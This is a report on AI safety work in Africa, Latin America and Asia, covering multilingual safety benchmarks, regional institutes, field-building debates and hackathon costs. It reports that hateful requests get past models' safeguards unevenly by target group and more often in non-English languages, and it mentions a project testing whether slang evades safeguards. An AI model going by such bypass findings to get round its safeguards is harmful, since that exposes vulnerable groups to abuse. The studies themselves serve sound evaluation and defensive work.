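Part of the reason is that models are trained on so little text in these languages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that African languages make up under 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of non-English web pages used to train models. A model can also misunderstand a phrase even when it has learned the words. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gives the example of a woman in labour who says that her waters have broken. In some local languages the phrase translates word for word as "thrown away water", and a health chatbot that takes it literally may miss an emergency.

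#### MiJaBench

The best-known Latin American contribution is MiJaBench, a test from the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) used it to examine whether models protect all minorities equally. They built 43,961 requests, in English and Portuguese, designed to make a model produce hate speech about one of 16 groups. They took the Portuguese material from a Portuguese-language collection instead of translating it, because insults often lose their meaning in translation. For example, a remark about watermelons can be a racial slur in American English but have no such meaning in Brazil.

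The team gave the requests to 14 models and measured how often each resisted. Within a single model, the rate varied by up to 42% depending only on which group the request targeted. One large model, Qwen-3-32B, resisted 31% of the English requests targeting Black people, but only 7% of those targeting people with mental disabilities and 8% of those targeting people with physical disabilities. The smallest model in the same family resisted almost no requests, so its rates differed little between groups. Larger models resisted more often, but the increase was mostly for requests targeting certain groups.

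The main gap in MiJaBench is in how well safeguards protect different groups, and it was narrower in Portuguese than in English. Black people were 12.3 points above the average in English and 4.9 points above it in Portuguese, while disabled people were 8.1 points below in English and 4.1 below in Portuguese. Brito and colleagues suspect that models have absorbed American arguments about who deserves protection through the English text that contains them. MiJaBench is sometimes taken as proof that safeguards are weaker in Portuguese, but it does not measure that.

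A Brazilian team's result supports the third view. They took a standard method, testing a model with hostile requests, and used it to find out which groups the model protects. Their findings were new for English as well. They also found a partial remedy. Training a small model on examples that left out Native Americans entirely raised its resistance to requests targeting them from 32% to 73%. The team didn't test harmless requests, so we can't tell whether the retrained model also began refusing ordinary questions. The commercial models they tested, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old.

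#### AfriGuard

A more recent test, *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), covers newer models and ten African languages, including Amharic and isiZulu. It has about 2,000 requests per language, written in pairs about the same local situation, with one request harmless and the other harmful. A model therefore can't score well by refusing everything that mentions a topic such as an election in Ghana.

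OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 98.8 out of 100 on handling risk in English and 96.7 in the African languages. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B fell from 87.5 to 68.5, and the older, smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76.0 to 32.2. The grader was another OpenAI model, which may have favoured Luna a little, although the team had people check a sample.

Some models also often failed to help with harmful requests in Wolof or Oromo only because their answers were garbled or incomplete. Counting these answers as refusals would make the models look safer than they were, and that apparent safety would disappear once the next version could write the language well.

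These results weaken the case for a regional agenda in one respect. If the best closed models are nearly as safe in Hausa as in English, the companies may be solving this problem without much help from researchers in Kano. That doesn't hold for the open models, which a small firm or a clinic is likely to run if it can't pay for the best closed ones. For these users, Azime and colleagues trained a filter that runs on modest hardware and performed about as well as models up to 30 times its size.

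The test is also only partly regional. The team used Grok 3, an American model, to write the situations, the requests and the model answers, and Google Translate to put them into the African languages. Three native speakers per language then judged whether the situations were realistic and labelled the requests. This was a sensible use of scarce time, and it spared people from inventing thousands of hateful messages. But if Grok's output didn't include a particular harm, the test could miss it altogether.

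#### Whether the laboratories could fix this alone

Lemofouet and colleagues' review contains evidence on both sides. In one study, translating a message into English and then checking it for toxicity worked better for most low-resource languages than checking it directly with a multilingual filter. Other teams transferred safety behaviour from one language to another by adjusting the model's internals, without new data from native speakers. A company in San Francisco could use either method without consulting anyone in Nigeria.

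A team in Singapore built a filter around local categories of harm and the local mix of English and other languages. The filter beat commercial ones on 17 tests. Adding crudely translated training data made it worse.

Translation seems to work well for harms that are much the same everywhere, such as instructions for fraud, and badly for harms that depend on local history or slang. Even when a central fix works, somebody who speaks the language has to confirm that it does. A local group can usefully do this, though it is a smaller role than setting the agenda.

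*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) gives such groups a starting point. It presents uneven protection as a matter of fairness and participation, since the people whom safeguards fail are often already marginalised. It also includes a plan that students with little computing power could follow.

#### The link to catastrophic risk

Most of these tests concern hate speech, bad advice and misinformation, but multilingual testing also matters to people who care only about catastrophe. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the frontier companies' industry body, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and serious cyberattacks. Nearly all tests for these risks are in English, although not everyone who wants to cause such harm writes in English.

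Local knowledge also matters because a model's answer that would be fairly harmless elsewhere may give an attacker real help in a country with weak controls on biological materials. The Frontier Model Forum wants more people who are fluent in other languages and have expertise in weapons or cybersecurity, and says this work needs deep regional partnerships.

A student club in Lagos is unlikely to become one of those partners soon. The forum prefers to work with government AI safety institutes, which most of these countries don't have. The test questions can be dangerous, export rules restrict who may see them, and the graders need to know both biology and Yoruba. A national group could still refer a bilingual microbiologist to this work, which might be more useful than anything else it does that year.

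### The African plan and the Cape Town hub

Segun and colleagues put an African institute near the top of their five-point plan. They also called for policy that starts from the human rights of the most vulnerable, public education about AI, an early-warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages, and a yearly safety and security forum under the African Union. Only 26.8% of the states they measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), a summary of the plan, names Kenya, Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa as the countries with meaningful activity.

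The plan would require a lot from governments that have other uses for their money. The part about languages has progressed the most, thanks to researchers. AfriGuard covers ten languages. In the readiness report, Azime and colleagues could rank 58 African languages by how ready they are for safety testing, and they put the rest of the continent's roughly 2,000 languages in a bottom category that needs basic support first. Covering 25 languages therefore looks achievable within a few years, but it would still leave out most of them.

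Two months after the plan came out, the University of Cape Town opened the aid-funded African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the Global Center on AI Governance, where several of the plan's authors work. The hub pays particular attention to women and girls who face AI-generated abuse and disinformation. It says it wants African views to shape international policy, so that Africans do more than respond to frameworks written elsewhere.

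Its teaching plans are broader than that mission. The hub lists an interdisciplinary honours course (a fourth year of university in South Africa) and another on technical AI safety in the mathematics department. It also plans workshops on testing models, quarterly hackathons and a curriculum on AI diplomacy for African policymakers. It advertises places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student.

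Twenty students is a small number, but the hub would offer them degrees and supervisors, which weekend clubs can't. A mathematics student in Cape Town could in principle use the hub to study loss of control, and another student could use it to study deepfakes. That seems healthier than making every newcomer pick a side in a dispute that began in California. These are still plans, and it is too early to judge what the hub's students will produce.

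### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Five organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026: Digital Futures Lab in India, the responsible AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) has a transcript of the event.

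Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab argued that many countries in the Global South are unlikely to get their own safety institutes soon, and that independent organisations can fill some of the gap because they see how people really use AI systems. She announced five projects for the first year:

- tests of AI models in several languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, for use in reporting incidents
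- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better evaluation methods, starting with effects on jobs
- a study of whether AI tools help doctors and other health workers

The guidance for buyers may be the cleverest of these. A government that can't regulate OpenAI can still refuse to buy a system that fails in the country's languages, and losing the contract would penalize the company. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant told the same meeting that companies currently face no penalty for being unsafe.

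Little on the list concerns loss of control or biological weapons. Gebru would see that as a strength. A donor who funds work on extinction would probably consider the project worthwhile but outside their field. A student who wants to work on catastrophic risk will need to look elsewhere.

Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre, pointed out that several AI safety networks were starting at once, in Africa, in China and through the United Nations. He wanted them to divide the work. Experienced people are scarce, so the same few risk spending their time at each network's launch events.

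### Which governments have an institute

Government institutes matter to local researchers because they can get access to models and sensitive tests that a club cannot. When Segun and colleagues wrote in 2025, the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada had set up institutes, but no African country had. India announced one in January 2025 that works largely through universities and other partners. At the Paris summit the following month, Brazil said it would create one with an environmental focus, but no Latin American government appears to be running one yet.

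Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, though it had no dedicated institute of its own when Segun and colleagues surveyed the continent. At the February 2026 launch of the new Global South network, Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said Kenya was the international network's only member from the Global South. He called the new network "timely but also late".

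As a member, Kenya joined a round of testing led by Singapore, in which the partners translated more than 6,000 requests into ten languages. According to the Frontier Model Forum, safeguards were consistently weakest against deliberate attempts to get round them, especially in languages other than English. Automated graders also disagreed with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Because Kenya takes part, a group in Nairobi has an office in its own government that could use its findings, while a group in Lagos or Bogotá would have to find a foreign institute willing to consider them.

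### The Deep Learning Indaba and Masakhane

African machine-learning researchers have already built a community without a strong local base. The Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly gathering for teaching and research, first met in Johannesburg in 2017 with about 300 people. Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, grew out of the same community in 2019. By February 2026 it was working on 50 languages, according to Chenai Chair, who directs its language hub.

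Masakhane, which began with translation, has since moved into safety. AfriGuard lists 23 authors, 13 of them affiliated with Masakhane, and acknowledges 30 annotators and translators by name, three for each language. The network can now test whether the newest American models are safe to use in Igbo, something few teams at the companies that built them could do without help.

The same list of authors shows how much of the work is still based abroad. The two lead authors work at Saarland University in Germany, other Masakhane members are at universities in London, Mexico and Spain, and the money came from the Lacuna Fund and Google.org. This is a fairly good example of the "brain circulation" economists hope for, because researchers who left kept working on their home countries' problems and gave people in Lagos and Addis Ababa a way to contribute without moving.

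An AI safety group can't simply copy this. Masakhane chose a problem that few outsiders were working on and that nobody could solve without native speakers, so a Twi speaker with no doctorate was useful on the first day. A beginner in the region who takes up interpretability has no such advantage over one in Berkeley. Machine-learning skills also lead to ordinary jobs in Nairobi or Accra, which kept people around while the community grew. The precedent therefore supports choosing problems where living in the region helps, much more than it supports taking up the standard agenda and hoping a community will form around it. Even with Masakhane's advantages, nine years passed between the first Indaba and AfriGuard.

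## Starting cautiously or growing quickly

Few AI safety organisers think they can wait nine years for results. By mid-2023, Brazil's national news had covered the idea that AI might cause human extinction, and people in many countries wanted to start groups at once. Renan Araujo advised them to go slowly. He had spent the previous year working on Condor Camp and had talked to dozens of people running similar projects in low- and middle-income countries. In the months after FTX collapsed, he had written two memos urging caution, and he still thought a bad start could do lasting damage.

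### Araujo's order of steps

One of his worries was that officials or professors who first met an unprepared group might decide that AI safety is a subject for amateurs. Many other interest groups wanted to talk to the same people about AI, so a disappointed official could turn to one of them instead.

Meeting officials might also backfire, because a minister who hears that AI will be enormously powerful may decide that the country has to catch up. Araujo compared AI to the Amazon, where Brazilian presidents of both left and right have treated environmental protection as a luxury for countries that are already rich. Araujo thought a skilled organiser could turn the wish to catch up into support for safety measures, though even this might feed a race between larger powers.

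He also worried that people who trained in AI safety might end up in capabilities research, and that a lot of weak work would make the good work harder to find.

He therefore recommended starting small, for example by teaching a few colleagues, and not advertising it much. He said organisers should ask experienced people for criticism before they have put months into a plan, though he noted that this can feel riskier to someone from a country where people don't routinely send rough drafts to near-strangers. He thought it was usually a mistake to begin with policy research or lobbying, and that a group should consider approaching policymakers only once it has a track record and the good opinion of experienced people.

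The order makes sense because mistakes in the early steps do little harm. A bad reading group wastes six people's evenings, but after a bad meeting at a ministry, the field may not get another for years.

Araujo was less sure of this advice than of his account of events since 2022, and he gave several ways he could be wrong. Groups might need to move faster, while the public is listening and before anyone else sets the tone of the debate. They might need to stop altogether, if training people speeds up AI more than it makes AI safe. Or countries might differ so much that lessons from Brazil don't apply elsewhere.

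### The case for moving quickly

The history of AI legislation in Latin America is probably the best argument against waiting. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* (2026), a survey by a Brazilian researcher, examines laws and bills in Brazil, Chile, Peru, Mexico and Colombia. All cite the European Union's AI Act as their model and adopt its rules on how people use AI, but none has a provision on loss of control or a threshold for the computing power behind a model. Brazil's bill, PL 2338, goes furthest, with some language on systemic risk and a duty to report serious incidents.

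That bill came out of several years of work and a dozen public hearings. A student in São Paulo who started a reading group in 2023 and waited until it had a track record could easily have missed all of it. An AI safety group had to be at the hearings to have any chance of changing the text there, though we can't know whether it would have succeeded.

Other organisations haven't waited. *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil*, from the established Brazilian think tank CEBRI, proposes a technical and advisory body that would balance AI's risks against its opportunities. If the government adopts something like it, CEBRI will have had a large say in what the institute tests. Brookings' *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America* describes the region's rules as still at an early stage and sees this as a unique opportunity, which presumably lasts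 only until the laws pass.

*The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people* (2026) makes a similar case for Africa. It argues that the most capable AI systems are arriving now in countries where few officials or researchers know anything about AI safety, and will keep arriving whether or not institutions are ready.

Supporters of early policy work add that so few people do it that a small contribution can make a difference. They mention a policy document based on the mistaken assumption that only European countries could join the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. Anyone who had read the treaty could have corrected this, even without a track record. But if one good submission can shape how a ministry thinks about AI, so can a bad one, so the small number of people doing this work is also a reason for Araujo's caution.

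ENAIS, a European network that supports local organisers, helps people start groups anywhere, but would especially like experienced professionals to do it because they attract others with similar experience. That preference is sensible in Germany, but harder to meet in Brazil, where the director of the Rio group could name only about five full-time AI safety researchers in 2024. A group that waited for one of them to be free to lead it might never start.

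Inexperienced people have founded good programmes. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, points out that full-time students at Stanford started MATS. In the same post, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, says that any rule of thumb that would have told people not to work on MATS early has proved wrong. But the students had senior researchers an hour's drive away, so their example supports starting without senior organisers, but not without senior mentors.

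The grantmaker also disagrees with Araujo about how good courses and events need to be. In her team's experience, they can change people's careers without being exceptionally good, so they are reasonable for many people to try. Some university students have gone from first contact to useful work in under a year.

Her main evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team funded among the four biggest influences on their careers, and a quarter named a university group. This is fairly good evidence that such groups bring people into the field. It provides almost no evidence about harm, because somebody who left after a bad first meeting and never came back would not have received the questionnaire.

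### Trainees who went into capabilities work

Araujo met people who accepted the arguments for AI safety, left a lower-income country for a fellowship, and then did capabilities research at a laboratory. He didn't say how many. He also mentioned at least three conversations at a conference with people who wanted to build AI apps. Training someone who goes on to build apps probably wastes a place, but it hardly brings dangerous AI closer.

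MATS has published counts of what its alumni work on, though its fellowship is based in an established centre. In 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and heard from 72 people, or 46%. Of these, 78% said they were working on alignment or controlling AI systems, some independently, and one person (1.4%) reported working on capabilities. Including two people who answered late would raise the capabilities count to three out of 74, or about 4%, but MATS warns that this overstates the share because it leaves out other late answers.

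According to MATS, two of the three alumni described working at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a huge collection of text, and one of those two also did alignment work. The third described working on start-ups meant to help AI safety, which seems odd to count as capabilities work. However, more than half of the alumni surveyed didn't reply, and those who had left for capabilities work had less reason to. In an analysis of a later survey, MATS warns that respondents are disproportionately engaged and successful.

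In the discussion under the grantmaker's post, someone from MATS writes that its longer-running career data show eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. That would mean 11% of those in either kind of job work on capabilities, a far higher share than in the survey. In a separate hand count of about 650 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, around 30 people (4.5%) were at frontier laboratories outside the designated safety teams, though some of them may well work in policy or operations.

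The available counts range from about 1% to 11%, depending on who replied and what counts as capabilities. No programme in Manila, Buenos Aires or Nairobi seems to have published such a count. Condor Camp's results on Manifund for its week in South Africa cover applications, new university groups and work on evaluations, all of which would appeal to donors. The share of trainees working on capabilities could be higher in countries with fewer safety jobs, where those who need a salary have less choice.

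Whether 11% is too many depends on how much harm one capabilities researcher does. With eight safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, the programme would be a net loss only if a capabilities researcher did more than eight times as much harm as a typical safety researcher does good. The commenter from MATS thinks one new safety researcher might make up for as many as 100 new capabilities researchers, but this is a guess that favours MATS.

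Another commenter defends the programmes with a hypothetical example. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. This is reassuring if the balance between the two groups is what matters, but 500 more capabilities researchers are still bad news if what matters is how many years we have before dangerous systems arrive.

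Some people in the same discussion also doubt the categories. Work that makes today's models obey their users may help companies sell them and build the next ones, without solving the harder problem of controlling systems much smarter than we are. On that view, a safety job title is weak evidence that someone is working on that problem, and all of these counts are too low.

I doubt that a small national group speeds up AI much when its graduates take capabilities jobs. A laboratory that hires a graduate of a Manila course would otherwise have hired somebody else, perhaps slightly less good. The effect on the group itself is larger, because if two people in a cohort of 13 leave for capabilities work, the group loses about 15% of what its donors paid for.

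### Whether early efforts spoiled later ones

Araujo had heard of professors and other experts in Brazil, India and Mexico who warned newcomers, including Condor Camp participants, that AI safety resembled a doomsday cult and wasn't rigorous. He thought this had put some people off. These are anecdotes, but they come from three countries, and he was in a good position to hear them.

However, they date from the months after November 2022, when the FTX collapse and reports of racism and sexual harassment involving prominent people had damaged the movement's reputation everywhere. The students' professors were reacting to what people had done in California and the Bahamas, not to any clumsiness by the students, and more patience in São Paulo wouldn't have prevented that. The episode is a good reason for a local group to be careful about whose name it uses, but it isn't evidence that a hasty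 local effort makes it harder for the next one to succeed.

Later events in Brazil suggest that any damage was limited. About a year afterwards, FGV was advertising its students' places at Condor Camp on its website, though it called the camp an event on "humanitarian problems", and publicity from a press office doesn't show that sceptical professors were persuaded. Condor Camp has since closed, but newer Brazilian organisations have become more involved in politics than it was. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* credits one of them, the AI governance centre CEGIA, with bringing safety into the country's governance debates.

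There could still be damage that nobody has recorded. Officials don't publicly explain why they stop answering emails, and organisers don't often write up meetings that went badly. The survey does report one continuing problem with reputation, which is that local institutions are wary of programmes that depend almost entirely on American effective altruist money. A group can face this wariness even after years of good teaching.

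There is even less evidence that weak work has lowered the quality of debate. Araujo cited one well-informed person who thought that applicants to AI safety teams hadn't improved in recent years. In May 2023 MATS acknowledged a similar criticism of field-building in general, that it brings in too many people who have naive views or defer too much to others. It also acknowledged the complaints about capabilities work and a shortage of jobs. So the worry isn't limited to poorer countries. It is also hard to test, because programmes can easily count applications and placements but struggle to see what becomes of people afterwards, as *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) points out.

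### The advice in late 2026

AI risk is now an ordinary political subject, and governments are planning institutes and writing laws whether or not local groups feel ready. Araujo doesn't appear to have published an update to his advice, but some of it fits current conditions better than the rest.

Asking for criticism early still takes very little effort. Starting small also remains sensible and doesn't require much experience, as a first-time organiser's event in Bogotá showed. The fear of speeding up AI has weakened. Even in 2023, a commenter told Araujo that it was too late to worry much about this, and he agreed that it mattered less than before, though he didn't want people to stop worrying. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker goes further, arguing that training programmes can add little to AI's speed now that so much commercial money goes into it.

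Waiting for a long record before talking to officials now looks like the weakest part of Araujo's sequence. In June 2026, Apart Research's *HackTalk* introduced CEGIA's director of strategy, Luis Enrique Urtubey De Césaris, as working at the same time on the bill PL 2338, on a Brazilian AI safety institute and on training in technical safety. It is too early to say whether this work has changed the bill. But a group that strictly followed Araujo's sequence would have left the bill and the institute for later, when Brazil might already have settled both.

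A new group can also rely on an established partner's track record. AI Safety Asia was only about a year old when it published its report with Brookings. A co-author with a reputation to protect is likely to catch an embarrassing mistake before a minister does. Preventing such mistakes was much of what Araujo wanted waiting to achieve.

The benefits of training beginners, the step he considered safest, have become less certain. One commenter on the grantmaker's post, who expects AI to overtake the best human experts around 2028, guesses that perhaps half of those who take up AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems as researchers. Others reply that newcomers can use the same systems to learn faster, and that much of the field's value lies in policy and public explanation. If the commenter is even roughly right, a group in Lusaka should probably reconsider any plan to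 spend three years teaching interpretability before speaking to anyone in government.

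## The first course, the first event and the organiser's time

Volunteers who start AI safety groups in lower-resource countries seem to run short of time before they run short of money or people who want to learn, judging by what organisers have published about their first year. More beginners often turn up than organisers expected, and a hackathon for 60 people can cost less than $2,500 in cash. But one person or a few volunteers do nearly all the work alongside a job or a degree, and they have little time left in the weeks after an event, when participants are deciding whether to continue.

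These accounts come from groups that survived. Someone whose reading group ended in its second month is much less likely to write about it, so the accounts probably make finding people look easier than it is.

### The first few people and the first course

Organisers usually find their first members in a community they already belong to. In Budapest in autumn 2022, an organiser with no scientific background led about ten people, mostly from the local effective altruism community, through a standard AI safety course that the organiser was also taking for the first time. This was manageable partly because some of them already knew more about the subject than the organiser did. The organiser would not have felt ready to teach strangers.

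Someone who lacks such a circle can practise on an existing course. *ENAIS AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter Spanish Edition* offered online study in February and March 2026 to Spanish speakers anywhere, at any level. Ángel Tenorio, one of its two facilitators, helped run AI Safety México's hackathon three months later.

A first course is likely to be small, and some people will drop out. Budapest AI Safety officially launched in February 2023 with the first half of a course compressed into one week, and 22 people applied. The organiser postponed the second half, expecting participants to join the weekly course when it reached that half, but most never did. The weekly course had 13 applicants, of whom ten started and seven finished. In the autumn, 19 people started, 12 finished the first part and about ten finished both.

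Preparation takes time even when the readings are free. Lucy and Josh, who founded a group at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver, report that the facilitators of its policy reading group spent two to four hours a week choosing texts and planning sessions, which about five people attended on average. Their introductory course was far more popular, with 58 applications in the first term. The founders had a grant, free dinners to offer and eventually a team of 12, which is more than most groups in Nigeria or Nepal can hope for. They still found that they had tried to do too much too quickly.

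A university can save an organiser some of this work. Lucy and Josh avoided registering as an official club because of the paperwork, and then struggled all year to find rooms. AI Safety Diliman, at the University of the Philippines, gets support from Kairos and has a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and manages its grants, so its student organisers have less administration to do. In Chile, student societies gave a new AI safety group an audience, help with logistics and most of the prize money for its first event.

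### Three hackathons

The Chilean group, at the Pontifical Catholic University in Santiago, held its event before it had run a course. Its organisers commented on *EA London Hackathon Retrospective*, an account of a one-day event on 11 February 2023, that the list of things London could have done better would be useful for their own event. Two weeks later they ran a "Thinkathon", a name they chose to attract people who might not come to a hackathon. Teams of up to four worked together for two days and had two more days to finish from home. Just over half the participants were about to start their first year of university. Of the 26 people who answered a survey afterwards, 76% had never heard of AI safety before the event.

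A political scientist in Bogotá with a full-time job and no hackathon experience had six weeks to prepare a host site for Apart Research's event in June 2026. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026) describes how he rented a large house where people could work at any hour and participants from other cities could sleep. Teams had 48 hours to write a four-to-eight-page report.

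AI Safety México had six organisers and about three months for the same event. *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers first identified people in Mexico who already worked on related problems, then agreed on shared topics with organisers elsewhere in Latin America. They held introductory talks in the months before the event. Most participants were students or people early in their careers from two partner universities, and none had done research in AI safety.

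| | Santiago, February 2023 | Bogotá, June 2026 | Mérida and Guadalajara, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied or registered | Not published | 179 | 106 |
| Took part | 40 in person, 10 online | 33 in person | 62 in person, 3 online |
| Submissions | 13 | 11 | 19 by the organisers' count |
| Venue | Free | Rented house | Free |
| Cash cost per person | About $35, including prizes | About $104 | About $35 |

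### Choosing participants and keeping them working

Gelves had room for about 40 people. He asked every applicant which problem they wanted to work on and how they would begin, and gave priority to people who had already engaged with AI safety. He thinks the answers predicted the quality of the reports better than credentials did, though he hasn't published a comparison.

Gelves accepted about 60 people, and 33 came. He now advises organisers to accept 50% more people than they have room for, but at 55% turnout they would need to accept about 73 people to fill 40 places, or roughly 80% more. Turnout was similar at the Mexican sites, where 61% of those who registered attended. At a hackathon in Budapest, about 45 people signed up and 18 came. Organisers who order food from the registration list will waste a lot of it. Gelves had prepaid for 40 people through Sunday, which was the day of a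 national election. One of his strongest applicants had to work at a polling station, and by Sunday 24 people were left.

In Santiago, people came, but many chose problems that were too hard. Two of the six challenges came from an international research competition. One was about AI systems that learn the wrong goal, and the other was about designing a system that lets people shut it down. About 77% of the teams, whatever their experience, started on one of these and soon got stuck. The organisers later thought they should have said how difficult the problems were and encouraged small steps. Two teams that instead tested whether language models give honest answers won first and third prize.

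The Mexican organisers held a three-hour rehearsal on the first day and found a different problem. Many participants expected to build a product they could show to customers, as they would at most hackathons. Mentors then had two days to turn the products into research questions. A rehearsal like this takes little time, and the Chilean teams would probably have benefited from one too.

Beginners also need someone to answer their questions. The Chilean group knew few people in the country with experience in AI safety, so it used mentors abroad, and participants rated their help 4.4 out of 5. In Bogotá, the governance mentors on site were good, but the strongest technical mentors were online, and the technical teams said they needed more support in person. In Budapest, newcomers rarely posted questions in the online chat with international experts. The organiser there recommends visiting each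 team about twice a day and helping it write down its question. Remote mentoring seems to work better when someone in the room helps teams in this way, and that person needn't be an expert.

Gelves admits other mistakes. He gave the opening talk to an early-career volunteer without checking the material, and the talk went badly. He had not published a list of participants and their ideas, so forming teams on Friday was confusing, and a strong participant left partly because he couldn't tell whom to work with. The internet connection was unreliable and the site had no computing credits, so people used their phones' data and paid for their own computing.

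### What a weekend costs

The Bogotá site spent about $3,430, of which Apart Research paid roughly $3,030. Food was the largest expense at $1,594, or $48 per attendee, which is more than the Mexican sites spent per person in total. The house cost $528 for three nights, so a free venue would have saved $16 per person, which explains little of the difference in spending between the two events. Gelves also paid for AI tools, advertising, rented furniture and travel for people from other cities.

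AI Safety México spent 38,728 pesos, about $2,280 at the exchange rate its organisers used. Their figure of $35 per participant includes three people who took part online. Without those three, the figure would be about $37.

Neither figure includes the organisers' work, and neither group has published its hours. If the six Mexican organisers each worked five hours a week for 12 weeks, they would have worked 360 hours. At $10 an hour, their time would be worth $3,600, which is more than the cash they spent, and the cost would rise to about $90 per person. If Gelves worked 15 hours a week for six weeks and another 40 over the weekend, his 130 hours would raise Bogotá's cost to about $143 per person. On these invented but fairly modest assumptions, Bogotá costs about 1.6 times as much per person as Mexico, compared with three times as much when organisers' time is left out. The Mexican event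 also relied on 12 speakers, 12 judges, six mentors and six other volunteers.

Apart Research provided the judging, prizes and online platform for all the sites. In *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent* (2025), JaimeRV puts the cost of launching one hackathon at about $12,500 for at least 300 people, or up to $42 each. Adding this to the assumed labour cost brings the total to about $185 per person in Bogotá and $130 in Mexico.

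That is still cheap compared with the $2,540 per person that Condor Camp spent on a week in South Africa. But a new group that wants to copy Bogotá's budget also needs an organisation like Apart to run the rest of the competition. The Chilean students had no such partner, and they had to find two new venues within a couple of days when it turned out their university could not host them.

### How good the projects were

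Colombian teams took all three winning places for Latin America, and two of those teams worked at the Bogotá site. Apart had divided the six winning places by region, with three for Latin America, two for Asia-Pacific and one for Africa, so the Bogotá teams competed for their $1,000 prizes only against other teams in Latin America.

The judges' scores for all 216 submissions are better evidence. A typical site should have about a fifth of its projects in the top 20%. Gelves lists 17 host sites, and the nine with at least six projects did as follows.

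| Host site | Projects | Projects in the top 20% | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogotá | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| São Paulo | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Buenos Aires | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Ho Chi Minh City | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Johannesburg | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| Cape Town | 14 | 3 | 21% |
| Bengaluru | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| Mérida | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| New Delhi | 21 | 2 | 10% |

Luck alone is unlikely to explain Bogotá's result. If the projects had been ranked at random, a site with 11 projects would have placed six or more in the top fifth only about 1% of the time, although the best of 17 sites will usually look better than it is. Selection is a more likely explanation. Gelves accepted about a third of his applicants and favoured those who already knew something about the field, so the site may have been better at choosing people than at teaching them. That is still useful for finding talent, but another organiser can't expect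 the same results from accepting anyone who registers.

The Mexican sites did worse than average. By their organisers' count, one of 19 submissions reached the top 20% and four reached the top half. By chance, about four would have reached the top 20% and nine or ten the top half. Montalvo and colleagues call the result notable because almost nobody had any experience, which seems fair. Gelves counts only 14 projects, nine from Mérida and five from Guadalajara. Participants reported their own locations, so the other five projects may have been listed elsewhere.

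At the smaller sites, a single team could determine the result. The Da Nang event page lists 16 people attending, but the city had only one submission, which reached the top 5%. Bengaluru had 14 submissions, and its event page had listed 81 people planning to come. Turnout can also vary widely at the same host. AI Safety South Africa's *AISSA x Apart* drew 13 people in Cape Town in November 2025, and the group's next one, about ten weeks later, drew two. In June the city produced 14 projects.

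People also did well without a host site. About 87 of the 216 submissions came from outside the 17 host cities, and they took more than half of the places in the top 5%. Four of the six winning projects came from outside those cities, including one by a Colombian team in Cali. So a rented house isn't necessary for strong work, though it may help people finish. In Bogotá, 25 of the 33 people who came on Friday contributed to a report.

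The best projects from Bogotá show that a local site can add work that would be hard to do well without people who know the country. One winning team built a public dataset of attacks in which illegal armed groups in Colombia used modified commercial drones, and another tested models for bias in cases of transitional justice, the legal process that follows an armed conflict. A Mexican team tested whether regional slang gets past a model's safeguards. These projects mostly address present harms, which the hackathon included alongside technical work relevant to catastrophic risk.

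### What the participants said they would do

After the weekend, 16 of the 33 people in Bogotá answered Apart's main survey, and 14 of them said they were actively trying to move into AI safety work. Gelves advises caution about this result. Those who stayed until Monday morning were more likely to answer than those who left on Saturday, and the application process had favoured people who were already interested. Participants weren't asked the same question before the weekend, so we can't tell how many were already trying to enter the field.

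The Vancouver group anonymously surveyed participants at the first and last sessions of its technical course, asking how far they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The 22 answers at the start differed little from the 16 at the end. This surprised Josh, who had expected good arguments to change many students' plans. He knows of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, but can't say how many of them would have done so anyway.

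Chile falls somewhere in between. Participants there reported a clear increase in their interest in AI safety, but they rated their earlier interest from memory after the event. People who enjoyed the weekend may have underestimated how interested they were before it.

Apart's own totals suggest that a single weekend rarely leads to a placement. By November 2025 it had counted more than 5,000 participants in 45 hackathons and 30 placements, most likely after longer programmes such as its research fellowship. That is about one placement for every 170 participants. At that rate, a site with as many participants as Bogotá's would produce one placement for every five events. Apart admits that it used to track few people at local sites, so the true rate is probably higher, but it would have to be far higher to match the survey.

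### The AI agents in Bogotá

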